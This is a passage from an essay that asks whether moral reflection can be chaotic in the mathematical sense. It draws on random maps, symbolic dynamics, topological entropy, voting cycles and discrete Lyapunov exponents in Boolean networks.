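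A finite system can still satisfy the other two of Devaney's three conditions. If the rule runs through all the outlooks in a single loop, every trajectory reaches every outlook, and every outlook is periodic. It would be odd to call this chaotic, since the system repeats the same loop forever and arbitrarily close starting points never move apart.

Computers are finite systems because they store each number with a limited number of digits. *When Chaos Meets Computers* shows that in ordinary computer arithmetic, every trajectory of the doubling map reaches zero within a limited number of steps. In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes any 1 that crosses the point. A number with fifty binary digits after the point therefore reaches zero in at most fifty steps. In exact arithmetic, 0.2 returns to itself every four steps and never reaches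 zero.

The proof assumes that the same rule applies at every step, which is not true if books and conversations count as outside events. Mungan and Witten study a physical case, a glassy solid sheared repeatedly one way and then the other, with one rule for each direction. A full round of shearing combines the two rules into a single rule on the same finite set, so the solid must eventually enter a cycle, although the cycle may take several rounds. Similarly, a congregation with finitely many possible outlooks that hears the same readings every year would end in a cycle. If the outside events follow no pattern, the outlooks need not repeat, but the irregularity may then come entirely from the events.

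### Rules chosen at random

A trajectory could visit all N states before it repeats. To study typical behavior, mathematicians use random maps, which assign each state a successor picked at random from all N states. These assignments then stay fixed. Only the choice of rule is random, so *The random map model* treats the result as a deterministic system whose states divide into the basins of several attractors.

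When a trajectory has visited k different states, the chance that its next state is one of them is k/N. The chance of k steps without a repeat is

(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − k/N), or about e^(−k²/2N) when k is much smaller than N.

This chance stays close to 1 until k approaches √N, then falls quickly. Summing these chances over all k gives the expected number of different states in the trajectory, about √(πN/2). The first state to recur is equally likely to be any of those already visited, so on average half the visited states belong to the lead-in and half to the cycle. Each therefore has an expected length of about √(πN/8), as Mungan and Witten report.

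The number of separate cycles grows much more slowly. According to Romero and Zertuche, in *The Asymptotic Number of Attractors in the Random Map Model*, Metropolis and Ulam posed the problem of finding it in 1953 and Kruskal solved it a year later. For large N the expected number is about

½ (ln 2N + 0.577).

With twenty judgments, N is 2²⁰ and its square root is 1,024, so the expected lead-in and the expected cycle are each about 640 steps. The expected number of cycles is ½(14.56 + 0.58), or between seven and eight. Romero and Zertuche find that for large N the variance of this number is about equal to its mean, so a rule with five or ten cycles would not be unusual. The cycles have very unequal shares of the starting points. On average, the component containing a randomly chosen outlook holds two-thirds of all outlooks.

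Suppose two people agree on nineteen of the twenty judgments. A random map assigns each outlook's successor independently, so their similarity has no effect on which outlooks they move to. After one step they disagree on ten judgments on average, as two people with randomly chosen outlooks would. The chance that they end up in the same cycle is about two-thirds, also the same as for a random pair. Even then, they may be at different points in the cycle and never hold the same outlook at the same time.

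There is no small difference that grows here, although the behavior looks very much like chaos. The smallest possible difference is one judgment, and it immediately becomes a difference of about ten. The starting point of a finite system can also be known exactly, so someone who knows the rule and all twenty answers can calculate the whole future without error, whereas in the doubling map any fixed number of digits is eventually too few.

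Physicists speak of a "chaotic phase" in networks of yes-or-no elements that influence one another, but Aldana, Coppersmith and Kadanoff, in *Boolean Dynamics with Random Couplings*, locate the transition between this phase and the ordered one in the limit of infinitely many elements. Some Lyapunov exponents are designed for finite sets, but a positive one would not make a finite system sensitive in the sense defined here.

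Random maps are probably a poor model of moral reflection. Romero and Zertuche cite a result that they are equivalent to networks in which each element depends on an unlimited number of others. In such a network, a person's view on taxation tomorrow could depend on every other view she holds today. People's convictions seem more loosely connected, and changing one might leave most of the others unchanged.

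Also, people who reflect are usually trying to make their views more coherent. *Evolution of overlaps between configurations in random Boolean networks* attributes the long cycles of these networks to the lack of an energy function, a quantity that the dynamics drive downwards. Incoherence could play this role in moral reflection. If every change of view reduced a person's incoherence, always judged by the same measure, she could never return to an outlook she had abandoned, and with finitely many outlooks she would have to stop. In a random map on twenty judgments, only about one starting outlook in 800 leads to an outlook that no longer changes. Reflective equilibrium is this rare in the model only because the model leaves out the search for coherence.

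### Would anyone live to see the cycle?

Someone who thinks such a system can be chaotic could reply that a cycle nobody will ever reach is irrelevant. This is a serious point, because the lead-in to the cycle grows very fast with the number of judgments. The table uses random maps and assumes one change of outlook a day.

| Judgments | Expected lead-in, in steps | Time at one step a day | Expected number of cycles |
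|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 640 | 1.8 years | 7.6 |
| 30 | 20,500 | 56 years | 11.0 |
| 40 | 657,000 | 1,800 years | 14.5 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 trillion years | 35.3 |

A person with forty independent convictions might well die long before she returned to an earlier combination of them, so the proof that she must eventually do so has little bearing on an actual life. But a finite system still lacks sensitive dependence, however long it runs before repeating, because its states are isolated and have no close neighbours at any step.

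A long, irregular lead-in isn't good evidence that differences grow either, even in systems with a continuous range of states. *Dynamical formation of stable irregular transients in discontinuous map systems* (2009) distinguishes transient chaos from stable irregular transients. In transient chaos, the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive, and the behaviour is sensitive to the starting point. In a stable irregular transient, the largest exponent is negative, so very small differences shrink, although the trajectory looks just as disorderly. Stable irregular transients usually occur in systems whose rules have jumps. Their length typically grows exponentially with the size of the system, so a large system never reaches its attractor in practice.

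According to *Stable chaos* (2009), the first examples of irregular behaviour without a positive Lyapunov exponent were a big surprise, because physicists had thought a positive exponent was necessary. The paper suggests that exponents based on differences of finite size suit these systems better than the usual ones. Someone whose views wander unpredictably for decades might therefore be quite insensitive to very small influences.

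A better argument for ignoring the cycle is that researchers study chaotic maps on computers, where, as *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) points out, every trajectory is eventually periodic. One of the paper's examples is the Gauss map, which replaces a number by the fractional part of its reciprocal. An earlier proof by the same author showed that the computed trajectories of this map stay uniformly close to a reference trajectory. The paper adds that the statistics of computed trajectories are not bad approximations to the true ones, for reasons nobody fully understands.

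A finite system can be a useful stand-in for a chaotic one. When a computer approximates a chaotic map, however, the chaos is a property of the exact map, which is defined on a continuous range of numbers. A list of twenty moral judgments can be treated as a similar approximation only if someone specifies the chaotic system it approximates.

### An unlimited supply of moral theories

A different reply is that there are infinitely many possible moral theories, because anyone can add another exception to a rule or consider another case. Benatti, Verjovsky and Zertuche, in *Discrete Dynamical Systems Embedded in Cantor Sets*, agree that a system of yes-or-no variables cannot be chaotic in the usual sense unless the number of states goes to infinity.

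Having infinitely many theories is not enough for chaos. Suppose we number the theories 1, 2, 3, and so on, count any two as one unit apart, and let reflection move from each theory to the next. This process never repeats, but it is not sensitive because every theory is isolated. Hamming distance also leaves every list isolated, since different lists differ in at least one entry. Benatti and his co-authors add that Hamming distance is not a proper distance on infinite lists, because many pairs differ in infinitely many entries.

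They instead count two lists as close if the lists share a long run of entries from the beginning. Every list then has others arbitrarily close to it, which makes strict chaos possible. One example is the process that Ceccherini-Silberstein and Coornaert call a shift, which deletes the first entry of a list at each step.

They also show that if we allow only some lists, and the shift never turns an allowed list into a forbidden one, then the shift is sensitive exactly when no allowed list is isolated. This matters for ethics because not every list of verdicts is coherent. Suppose anyone who agrees with Jeremy Bentham about a certain thousand cases must, to be consistent, agree with him about all the others. Bentham's list is then isolated among the coherent ones, so the shift on coherent lists is not sensitive, even if there are infinitely many of them.

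Each theory can be finite in length, because a short rule can settle infinitely many cases, but there can be no upper limit on how long the theories get. Only finitely many theories fit into a million words, so a reflector who could not hold a longer one would again have only finitely many possible positions. This reply therefore requires a reflector with unlimited memory, whose reflection is affected by differences between theories that agree on every case considered so far. These assumptions may be acceptable in a thought experiment about perfect reflection, but no human being or actual computer has unlimited memory.

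### Continuous states behind the positions

For actual people, the most promising reply is that value positions are coarse labels on something continuous, such as the physical state of a brain or a person's degrees of belief. Such labels are common in science. Aldana and colleagues defend using yes-or-no variables for quantities that vary continuously but have important effects when they cross a threshold, such as the potential at which a neuron fires.

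Two positions are enough for strict chaos if the underlying state is continuous. Suppose a person accepts a judgment when her degree of belief in it is at least 0.5 and rejects it otherwise, and suppose, unrealistically, that her degree of belief follows the doubling map. If she starts at 0.2, she rejects the judgment twice, then accepts it twice, and repeats this pattern forever. Someone who starts at 0.2001 first disagrees with her after 12 steps, when her degree of belief is 0.2 and theirs is 0.6096. From almost every starting point, the answers never settle into a repeating pattern.

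Neither proof applies here, because there are infinitely many states and none of them is isolated. But defending chaos this way means giving up the idea that positions follow a deterministic rule of their own. At step 11 the two people hold the same position and have given the same answers so far, yet their next answers differ. The underlying state is chaotic, and closeness has to be measured between underlying states rather than positions.

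The state must also be continuous in a way that affects reflection. If people hold degrees of belief only to the nearest percentage point, each judgment has 101 possible values and the system again has finitely many states. Differences far below one percentage point would have to persist and influence later steps despite chance disturbances in the brain.

Finally, continuity makes chaos possible but does not guarantee it. If two people's degrees of belief each move halfway towards the same fixed value at every step, the gap between them halves each time, and they converge. Anyone who claims that moral reflection is chaotic needs evidence that something in it magnifies small differences, and should say where this happens. It might happen in the reasoning itself, for example if a slight change in one conviction alters the weight a person gives to many others. Or it might happen among her neurons,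 independently of her reasons. Her brain would then be chaotic, and her moral views would be unstable because they depend on it, but this would not show that moral arguments magnify small disagreements.

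## Can symbolic dynamics describe jumps between moral positions?

Someone observing a person's moral development usually sees a series of positions and never the full underlying state. Symbolic dynamics suits this situation because it studies a system through the sequences of labels its trajectories produce. Li and Lan (2026), in *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns*, credit Morse and Hedlund with founding the theory in 1938.

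The method has three steps:

1. Divide the state space into finitely many regions that do not overlap and that together contain every state. This division is a partition. Give each region a label.
2. Follow a trajectory and write down the label of the region it occupies at each step. The result, for example ABAAB…, is the trajectory's itinerary.
3. Replace the update rule with the shift map, which deletes the first label of a sequence. If a state has the itinerary ABAAB…, its successor has BAAB…, because the successor's trajectory is the same one without its first state.

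Every system gets the same simple rule in this way, so systems differ only in which sequences are possible.

Mainieri and Cvitanović, in *Qualitative dynamics, for pedestrians*, describe a ball that bounces between three round disks. They number the disks and record the order in which the ball hits them. The ball cannot hit the same disk twice in a row, so 11, 22 and 33 never occur, but if the disks are far enough apart, all sequences without these repeats do. Two balls that start very close together both hit disks 2, 3, 1 and 3. Then one escapes, while the other goes on to hit 2, 3, 2 and 1.

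A transition matrix is a table of the possible moves between regions, with a 1 where one region can follow another and a 0 where it cannot. If each region spreads in one step over the whole of every region it reaches, the table determines exactly which sequences of regions are possible. Otherwise, which region can come next may depend on earlier regions as well as the current one.

### Later labels and finer detail

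We can label the first half of the doubling map's interval 0 and the second half 1. A number's itinerary is then its binary expansion, and each step of the map deletes the first digit. In binary, 0.2 is 0.0011001100110011… and 0.2001 begins 0.0011001100111001. They share their first twelve digits, so their labels first differ at step 12. Their thirteenth digits differed from the start, but a 1 in that position adds only 1/8,192 to a number.

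Seen this way, the rule adds nothing to the starting state. Each step brings one more digit to the front and, because of sensitivity, later labels give finer detail about where the trajectory began.

If moral reflection works like this, something in a person has to correspond to the later digits. Her unexamined intuitions are one candidate. Most people would react to many cases they have never considered, and two friends who agree about every case they have discussed may disagree about the next one. If each new case draws on one new intuition, and the intuitions never run out, a person's verdicts form a sequence that shifts by one place at each step, and the process is formally sensitive.

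But it would be odd to say that reflection had made the two friends diverge, since their intuitions differed all along and they have only now discovered it. Also, in a pure shift no verdict affects the next, whereas someone looking for reflective equilibrium adjusts her judgment of a new case to fit what she has already decided. Unexamined intuitions would produce something more like real divergence if each one changed how she handled later cases, but then the shift on a fixed list would no longer describe her.

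The other candidate for the later digits is neural detail. *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics* (Atmanspacher and beim Graben, 2018) treats mental states as labels on regions of a neural state space. Many patterns of neural activity count as the same mental state, so the later digits could be differences between those patterns that a record of positions leaves out.

Atmanspacher and beim Graben note that researchers have often reported evidence of chaotic processes in the brain. The labels can still be regular. In one of their examples, the labels are "wakefulness" and "sleep", and with a suitable time step they alternate, however complicated the neural activity is.

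### Counting histories of two positions

Suppose a person moves between two moral positions. In position A she accepts ordinary obligations to family and strangers. In position B she believes she must give away most of her income. We record her position once a year and find that she is never at B two years in a row, though any other sequence is possible.

There are 2 possible histories of one year (A and B), 3 of two years (AA, AB and BA), 5 of three years (AAA, AAB, ABA, BAA and BAB) and 8 of four years.

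A simple argument gives the rest. Let Nₙ be the number of histories of length n. A history that ends in A can have any possible history of length n − 1 before the A. A history that ends in B must have an A just before it, and any possible history of length n − 2 before that. So

Nₙ = Nₙ₋₁ + Nₙ₋₂.

If the numbers eventually grow by a constant factor r at each step, then r² = r + 1, and the positive solution is r = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The topological entropy is ln r, or about 0.481.

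| Years (n) | Histories without BB | All sequences of A and B | (1/n) ln Nₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.536 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 144 | 1,024 | 0.497 |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.483 |

The transition matrix gives the same answer. Its rows are (1, 1), because A or B can follow A, and (1, 0), because only A can follow B. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Symbolic dynamics* states that the entropy is the logarithm of the matrix's largest positive eigenvalue. The eigenvalues here are the solutions of r² = r + 1.

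A deterministic rule can produce exactly these finite histories. One such rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 1.618… and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Region A contains the numbers below 0.618…, and region B contains the rest. The rule stretches region A over the whole interval and region B over region A only, so B never follows B. It also multiplies very small gaps between numbers by 1.618… at each step, so its Lyapunov exponent is also 0.481.

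The entropy measures the variety of possible histories. In the long run, each extra year multiplies their number by 1.618, compared with 2 if there were no restriction. The entropy doesn't depend on the distance between A and B, so it would be the same if they were two views on a minor question, such as tipping in restaurants.

Reflection with zero entropy can still lead to different answers. Suppose a student starts undecided and may later become either a Kantian or a utilitarian for good. There are 2n + 1 possible histories of length n: one in which she is still undecided, and n for each theory, depending on when she adopts it. This number grows only linearly with n, so the entropy is zero. We cannot tell from the entropy which theory she will adopt, or whether a small difference would have led her to the other.

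### The choice of partition

All of this depends on where the observer draws the lines between positions. A partition is generating if no two states produce the same sequence of labels. Cutting the interval in half gives a generating partition for the doubling map, because the labels are a number's binary digits, and these determine the number.

The lecture notes *VO Special Topics in Stochastics* (2019) give an example of a partition that is not generating. The interval is treated as a circle, with the numbers between ¼ and ¾ labelled "middle" and the rest labelled "outer". Then x and 1 − x have the same labels forever, even when their trajectories are far apart. For example, 0.2 goes to 0.4, then 0.8, then 0.6, while 0.8 goes to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4, and both itineraries run outer, middle, outer, middle. Every sequence of the two labels can still occur, so the entropy is the correct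 ln 2. A partition can therefore give the correct entropy without being generating.

A badly placed line can also make some possible sequences seem impossible. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000) studied the tent map in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*. This map doubles numbers up to ½ and sends any larger x to 2 − 2x. With the line at ½, the partition is generating and every sequence of the two labels occurs. They moved the line to 1,024 places and counted the sequences that appeared in a trajectory of about a million points.

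The entropy was usually too low, because some sequences had disappeared. But it did not fall steadily as the line moved further from ½, because sequences that disappeared at one placement could reappear at another. Bollt and colleagues found similar behaviour in measurements of a chemical reaction, and recommended "extreme caution" in interpreting results from arbitrarily placed lines.

The rule that B never follows B can arise from where an observer draws the line between positions. Suppose a person's degree of belief in the demanding view follows the tent map, and an observer records B whenever it is above ⅔. If x is above ⅔, then the next value, 2 − 2x, is below ⅔, so there are never two Bs in a row, and the recorded sequence has an entropy of 0.481. A second observer who draws the line at ½ will see consecutive Bs and find an entropy of 0.693. Both have recorded the same person accurately,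 but the first would be wrong to conclude that the entropy of her changes in belief is only 0.481.

A partition can make even a stable system look sensitive. Suppose a person's outlook moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn each year, and we label the two halves of the circle A and B. Someone who starts 0.0001 of a turn away from her always stays exactly that far away. But about once in 5,000 years, a boundary between the halves falls between them, and they receive different labels. If we judge closeness only by how long two records agree, the records satisfy the definition of sensitive dependence, although the underlying gap never grows. Entropy is a useful check here. It is zero because the number of possible histories grows only in proportion to their length.

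Nobody knows where the right lines are for moral reflection. Li and Lan report that mathematicians have proved the existence of generating partitions only for hyperbolic systems, which uniformly stretch distances in some directions and shrink them in others. *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (2026) describes a method for approximating the right lines from a system's unstable periodic trajectories, but applying it to a person would require measurements of her state that no one has.

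Atmanspacher and beim Graben think an ad hoc partition is unlikely to be generating. They also think there may be no well-defined way to translate between descriptions based on different partitions, and suggest this may be one reason psychology has so many competing models. Labels such as "Kantian" and "utilitarian" come from the history of philosophy, so there is no particular reason to expect a partition based on them to be generating either.

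Atmanspacher and beim Graben note that systems that come to rest have no generating partition. If reflection settles down, the useful regions are instead the sets of states that lead to each resting place. But an observer would have to know where reflection leads before she could draw these regions, and that is usually what she wants to find out.

### Coin tosses with the same histories

Even with a perfect partition, positive entropy does not show that a process is deterministic. A fair coin can produce every sequence of heads and tails, just as the doubling map can produce every sequence of 0s and 1s, and both have an entropy of ln 2. Different histories under the doubling map require different starting points, whereas a person whose moral positions changed by coin flip could have had any of those histories from the same starting state.

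The two-position example also works without determinism. Suppose the person tosses a coin whenever she is at A, moves to B if it lands heads, and always returns from B to A the following year. Her possible histories are those counted above, and their entropy is 0.481. A deterministic process can also produce the same sequences with the same frequencies, which limits what statistical tests on such a record can establish.

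Topological entropy also takes no account of probability. If the coin lands heads only once in twenty tosses, the person spends most of her life at A, but the set of possible histories is unchanged. A different quantity, the entropy rate from information theory, weights histories by how likely they are. If the probability of moving from A to B is p, she spends 1/(1 + p) of her time at A, and the entropy rate is

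−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]/(1 + p).

The entropy rate is 0.462 for a fair coin and 0.189 when p is one in twenty, and it peaks at 0.481 when p is about 0.38. That peak equals the topological entropy, in line with a general theorem, cited by Blanchard, that the topological entropy is the least upper bound of the entropy rates of all the statistically steady processes the system allows. So the topological entropy describes how unpredictable a person could be within the rules, though she may be much more predictable.

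### Voting cycles

*Statistical mechanics of voting* (Meyer and Brown, 1998) applied these ideas to discrete alternatives with no defined distance between them. Political scientists had described some voting procedures as "chaotic" because the outcome could cycle, and Meyer and Brown wanted to make this description precise.

Suppose three voters rank three alternatives as a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. The group then prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two votes to one. The group starts with one alternative and votes on a series of challengers, called the agenda, with the winner of each vote facing the next challenger. The list of winners is a sequence of symbols.

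Each winner either survives the next vote or loses to the one alternative that beats it, so the number of possible histories doubles with each vote. The entropy is therefore ln 2, or 1 in the base-2 logarithms that Meyer and Brown use. If the second voter changes her ranking to c > b > a, c beats both of the others. Once c has won, it keeps winning, and the entropy is zero.

Meyer and Brown prove that the entropy is positive exactly when the group's preferences contain a cycle. If there is no cycle, we can list the alternatives so that the winner only moves in one direction along the list. All the eigenvalues of the transition matrix are then 1, so the entropy, which is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, is zero. If there is a cycle, the winner can stay the same or move one place along the cycle at every vote, so there are at least 2ⁿ histories of length n from any alternative in the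 cycle.

Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule for three or more alternatives will produce a cycle for some set of rankings if the rule respects unanimous preferences, compares two alternatives only by how the voters rank those two, and doesn't let one voter decide everything. Such rankings may be uncommon, though. With three voters, three alternatives and majority rule, Meyer and Brown find a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases.

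They conclude that a system with positive entropy is chaotic and has all three of Devaney's properties, including sensitive dependence. This is true of the three-way cycle, but not of every case with positive entropy. They mention in a note that the entropy does not distinguish a cycle among the most preferred alternatives from one among the least preferred. Suppose b, c and d form a cycle but a beats all of them. The entropy is still 1, because the group can go around the cycle until someone proposes a, which then wins and is never replaced. The only possible sequence that begins with a is aaaa…, which makes it isolated, so the system as a whole does not have sensitive dependence. The group would end up at a under any agenda that eventually included it.

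The source of the sensitivity also matters. UC San Diego's press release *Chaos at the polls* (1998) reported that even a slight change in the order of the choices would make the results completely unpredictable several elections later. Order does affect the outcome in the three-way cycle, where the last alternative always wins if the chair introduces each one once.

But a single change in the agenda usually has only a short-lived effect. Suppose two committees with the same cyclic preferences have different current winners, and from now on they follow the same agenda. One of the two current winners beats the other. When that alternative is the challenger, both committees choose it, and they agree from then on. If each challenger is a random choice from the three alternatives, this has a one-in-three chance of happening at each vote, so the chance that the committees still differ after ten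 votes is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

So when two histories agree for a million votes and then separate, they do so because their agendas differ from that point on, not because the voters magnify a small difference. Meyer and Brown's system counts as sensitive because its state is an entire future sequence of winners, which already reflects the agenda. The agenda has the same role as the later binary digits in the doubling map.

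### From a committee to one person

Much of this carries over to a single person, because Meyer and Brown's construction needs only a result for each pair of alternatives, whether from a vote or from one person's judgment. Suppose someone finds a rights-based view more convincing than utilitarianism, utilitarianism more convincing than virtue ethics, and virtue ethics more convincing than the rights-based view. This could happen if she finds a different consideration decisive in each comparison. The books she reads are the agenda, and after each one she keeps the better of her current view and the one in the book. Her possible histories then have an entropy of ln 2, and the order of her reading list may determine where she ends up.

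If her comparisons contain no cycle and no ties, one view beats all the others. She will settle on that view whatever order she reads the books in, as long as she eventually reads about it. So on this model, whether her reflection has positive entropy depends on whether her comparisons contain a cycle, and a researcher could check for one by asking her to compare the views.

The model leaves out much of what people do when they reflect. It assumes that the person's comparisons never change, that she compares only two views at a time, and that she forgets the views she has rejected. An actual person might notice that she has returned to the view she started with and take this as a sign that one of her comparisons was mistaken. In the press release, Meyer acknowledged that people's rationality is open to debate, but he said the results would certainly apply to software agents with exact sets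 of preferences.

A closer analogy to chaotic reflection would be a process that generates its own irregularity, without an outside agenda. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) studies a similar process, a model of approval voting in which voters adjust their ballots after each poll. It estimates the entropy by counting the different strings of 4 to 11 consecutive winners, and finds positive values for some combinations of the voters' attitudes to risk. The estimate could still be misleading if the winners eventually repeat in a cycle much longer than 11 polls, so the paper also plots very long trajectories to look for one. A person would resemble these voters if her current view affected how much weight she gave the next argument, and that weight affected her next view. Her changes of mind could then be irregular even if she went over the same few arguments in the same order every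 year.

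## Is there a Lyapunov exponent for discrete systems?

The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is calculated from the slopes of a smooth rule. A rule that moves people between lists of yes-or-no judgments has no slopes, and the smallest gap between two different lists is one judgment. Cryptographers, biologists and physicists have faced the same problem in their own discrete systems and have proposed several substitutes. All of these need a definition of which states are neighbours. They also rely on a limit of ever larger systems, because finite systems cannot be strictly chaotic. So their relevance to moral views depends on whether outlooks have suitable neighbours, and on how well results for that limit apply to someone with a few dozen convictions.

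### Outlooks in a row

Amigó, Kocarev and Szczepanski (2006), in *Theory and Practice of Chaotic Cryptography*, define a discrete Lyapunov exponent for use in designing ciphers. They assume that the rule F is a permutation, which means that no two states have the same successor. They put the M states in order, number them from 0 to M − 1, choose a metric d, and compare the distance between neighbours before and after one step:

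λ = 1/(M − 1) × the sum of ln [d(F(i), F(i + 1)) / d(i, i + 1)], for i from 0 to M − 2.

The exponent is an average over the M − 1 neighbouring pairs. If d is the ordinary distance between whole numbers, neighbours start 1 apart, so the exponent is the average logarithm of their distance after the step.

Suppose there are nine moral outlooks, numbered 0 to 8. One rule adds 1 to the number, and another multiplies it by 4 and adds 1. In both cases we keep only the remainder after dividing by 9.

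| Outlook | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next, adding 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Next, multiplying by 4 and adding 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

When the rule adds 1, seven of the eight neighbouring pairs stay 1 apart. The last pair, 7 and 8, goes to 8 and 0, which are 8 apart, so the exponent is (ln 8)/8, or 0.26. The multiplying rule puts five of the pairs 4 apart and the other three 5 apart, so its exponent is (5 ln 4 + 3 ln 5)/8, or 1.47.

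Each rule runs through all nine outlooks in a single cycle, although the multiplying rule seems much more chaotic. The multiplying rule visits them in the order 0, 1, 5, 3, 4, 8, 6, 7, 2 before returning to 0. If we renumber the outlooks in that order, it becomes the rule that adds 1, and its exponent falls from 1.47 to 0.26, even though the person still moves through the same outlooks in the same sequence. The exponent is therefore meaningful only if the outlooks have a natural order.

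Taking the limit does not help. Amigó and colleagues call a family of permutations "discretely chaotic" if the exponent approaches a positive, finite number as M grows. The two exponents are 0.13 and 1.59 with 27 outlooks, and 0.05 and 1.50 with 81. If we keep tripling the number of outlooks, the first approaches 0 and the second approaches ln 4, or about 1.39. By this definition only the multiplying rule is discretely chaotic, even though renumbering the outlooks turns one rule into the other at every one of these sizes.

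Amigó and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent depends on the order as well as the metric. Their states have a natural order because they are small pieces of an interval on which a chaotic map acts. They cite a theorem that the discrete exponent approaches the map's ordinary Lyapunov exponent as the pieces get smaller. A few moral questions, such as how much weight to give animal suffering, have answers with a natural order of this kind, from none to as much as human suffering. Whole moral outlooks don't have such an order, and it is hard to see, for example, what would settle whether a Confucian belongs between a Kantian and a utilitarian.

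Even with a natural order, the discrete exponent describes only one step, whereas an ordinary exponent describes sustained growth and doubles when the rule is applied twice. For the multiplying rule on nine outlooks, two steps have an exponent of 1.01 and three steps have an exponent of 0.26, because three steps send outlook i to i + 3 and put nearly all the neighbours back side by side. The discrete exponent is also never negative with ordinary distances between whole numbers, because a permutation keeps different outlooks distinct, so neighbours that start 1 apart end at least 1 apart. This is a serious limitation for a model of reflection, since people with different views sometimes come to agree. Amigó and colleagues mention that the definition extends to rules that are not permutations.

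One could avoid ordering whole outlooks by treating two of them as neighbours if they differ in one judgment. Zang, Fan and colleagues (2012), in *Research of Lyapunov Exponent of S-boxes*, redefined the exponent in this way, using Hamming distance, for the substitution tables used in ciphers. The choice of distance can change whether a rule counts as sensitive. With eight states, the permutation with the largest possible exponent under ordinary distance, 1.48, sends 0, 1, 2, …, 7 to 4, 0, 5, 1, 6, 2, 7, 3. If we write the eight numbers in binary, as lists of three yes-or-no judgments, this rule moves the first two judgments one place to the right and puts the last one at the front, reversed. Two lists that differ in one judgment still differ in exactly one after the step, so the exponent under Hamming distance is 0.

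### A web of judgments

Moral judgments usually depend on one another. For example, someone's view on whether the state may ban smoking might depend on what she thinks about paternalism, harm to bystanders and personal liberty. Random Boolean networks, which scientists first used to model how genes switch one another on and off, have a similar structure. Each of N items is either yes or no, and its next value depends on K other items chosen at random. A randomly filled table gives that next value for every combination of the K inputs, and p is the proportion of entries that are yes.

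Luque and Solé, in *Lyapunov Exponents in Random Boolean Networks*, accept that such a network cannot be chaotic in the standard sense. They instead call it chaotic if the changes caused by flipping a single item grow to a size comparable to the whole network. Physicists call this growth "damage spreading."

The calculation of how fast damage spreads uses an approximation by Derrida and Pomeau. Suppose two copies of the network disagree on a proportion d of their items. The K inputs to an item are all the same in both copies with probability (1 − d)^K, and then the item's next value is also the same. If any input differs, the two copies look up different entries in the table, and two random entries differ with probability 2p(1 − p). After one step, the proportion of disagreement is therefore

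2p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − d)^K].

When d is small, this is approximately 2p(1 − p)K times d. The exponent is the logarithm of that factor:

λ = ln [2p(1 − p)K].

Suppose two people each have a web of 10,000 moral judgments and disagree on 10 of them, with p = 0.5. The table shows the average number of disagreements later on.

| Inputs per judgment (K) | Exponent | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | In the long run |
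|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 0, but very slowly |
| 3 | 0.41 | 517 | 3,628 | 3,820 |

With three inputs per judgment (K = 3), the disagreement grows by almost half at each step at first, then levels off at about 38% of the web. The exponent also depends on the bias p. If 90% of the entries are "yes", changing an input seldom changes the verdict, and the exponent is −0.62. Luque and Solé put the transition for K = 3 at about p = 0.79.

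This exponent suits moral views better than the one for permutations, because it doesn't require outlooks to be ordered. Its neighbour relation at least makes sense for moral views, since two outlooks are neighbours if they differ in one judgment. But all judgments count equally, so a change of mind about tipping is as large as one about torture.

Small differences can die out even when the exponent is positive. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, a changed judgment changes 1.5 others on average at the next step, but sometimes it changes none. In a very large random network with these values, about 42% of single changes die out.

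The formula also assumes that the network is very large and randomly wired. The approximation redraws the connections and tables at every step, which would mean that a person's reasons for opposing the death penalty today have no bearing on her reasons tomorrow. Luque and Solé report Derrida's finding that fixed and redrawn networks have the same transition point in the limit of infinitely many items, and their own simulations of 10,000 items agree closely with the formula. In *Dynamics of Boolean networks*, Mozeika and Saad (2011) identified cases where the approximation is valid and others where it fails.

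The connections within a moral outlook are probably not random. In a large random network, an item's inputs hardly ever depend on one another over a few steps. But a religious person's views on abortion, euthanasia and suicide may all depend on her belief that life is sacred, and may also support one another.

The exponent also depends on how the inputs combine. Suppose each judgment has three independent inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no. If an act is permissible only when it is honest, harmless and consented to, changing one input alters the verdict only when the other two conditions hold, which happens a quarter of the time. One changed judgment then changes 0.75 others on average, and the exponent is −0.29. If the verdict is "yes" whenever an odd number of inputs are "yes", changing any one input reverses it, and the exponent is ln 3, or 1.10. For K = 3 and p = 0.5 the formula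 gives 0.41, which is an average over all the ways of combining inputs. People probably combine reasons in ways much closer to the first example than to the second.

Biologists have found that real gene networks are more stable than random ones. *Stability of Linear Boolean Networks* (2022) notes that in most biological models the transition comes at an average number of inputs substantially above 2. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) attributes some of this stability to canalization, in which a few inputs largely decide the outcome regardless of the others. It cites recent work that replaces K with an "effective" number of inputs to account for canalization. A moral outlook in which a few considerations, such as cruelty, usually settle the matter would be canalized in the same way.

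Researchers have also adapted the approximation to less random systems. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) applies it to networks in which each item switches when the weighted sum of its inputs crosses a threshold, and some items influence many more others than the rest do. Such networks are closer to how a person might weigh reasons. *Phase Transition in Random Networks with Multiple States* extends the exponent to items with more than two possible values. If "unsure" is a third answer and all three are equally common, two random answers differ two-thirds of the time instead of half. The exponent for K = 2 then rises from 0 to ln(4/3), or about 0.29. So whether the exponent is positive can depend on how many answers the model allows.

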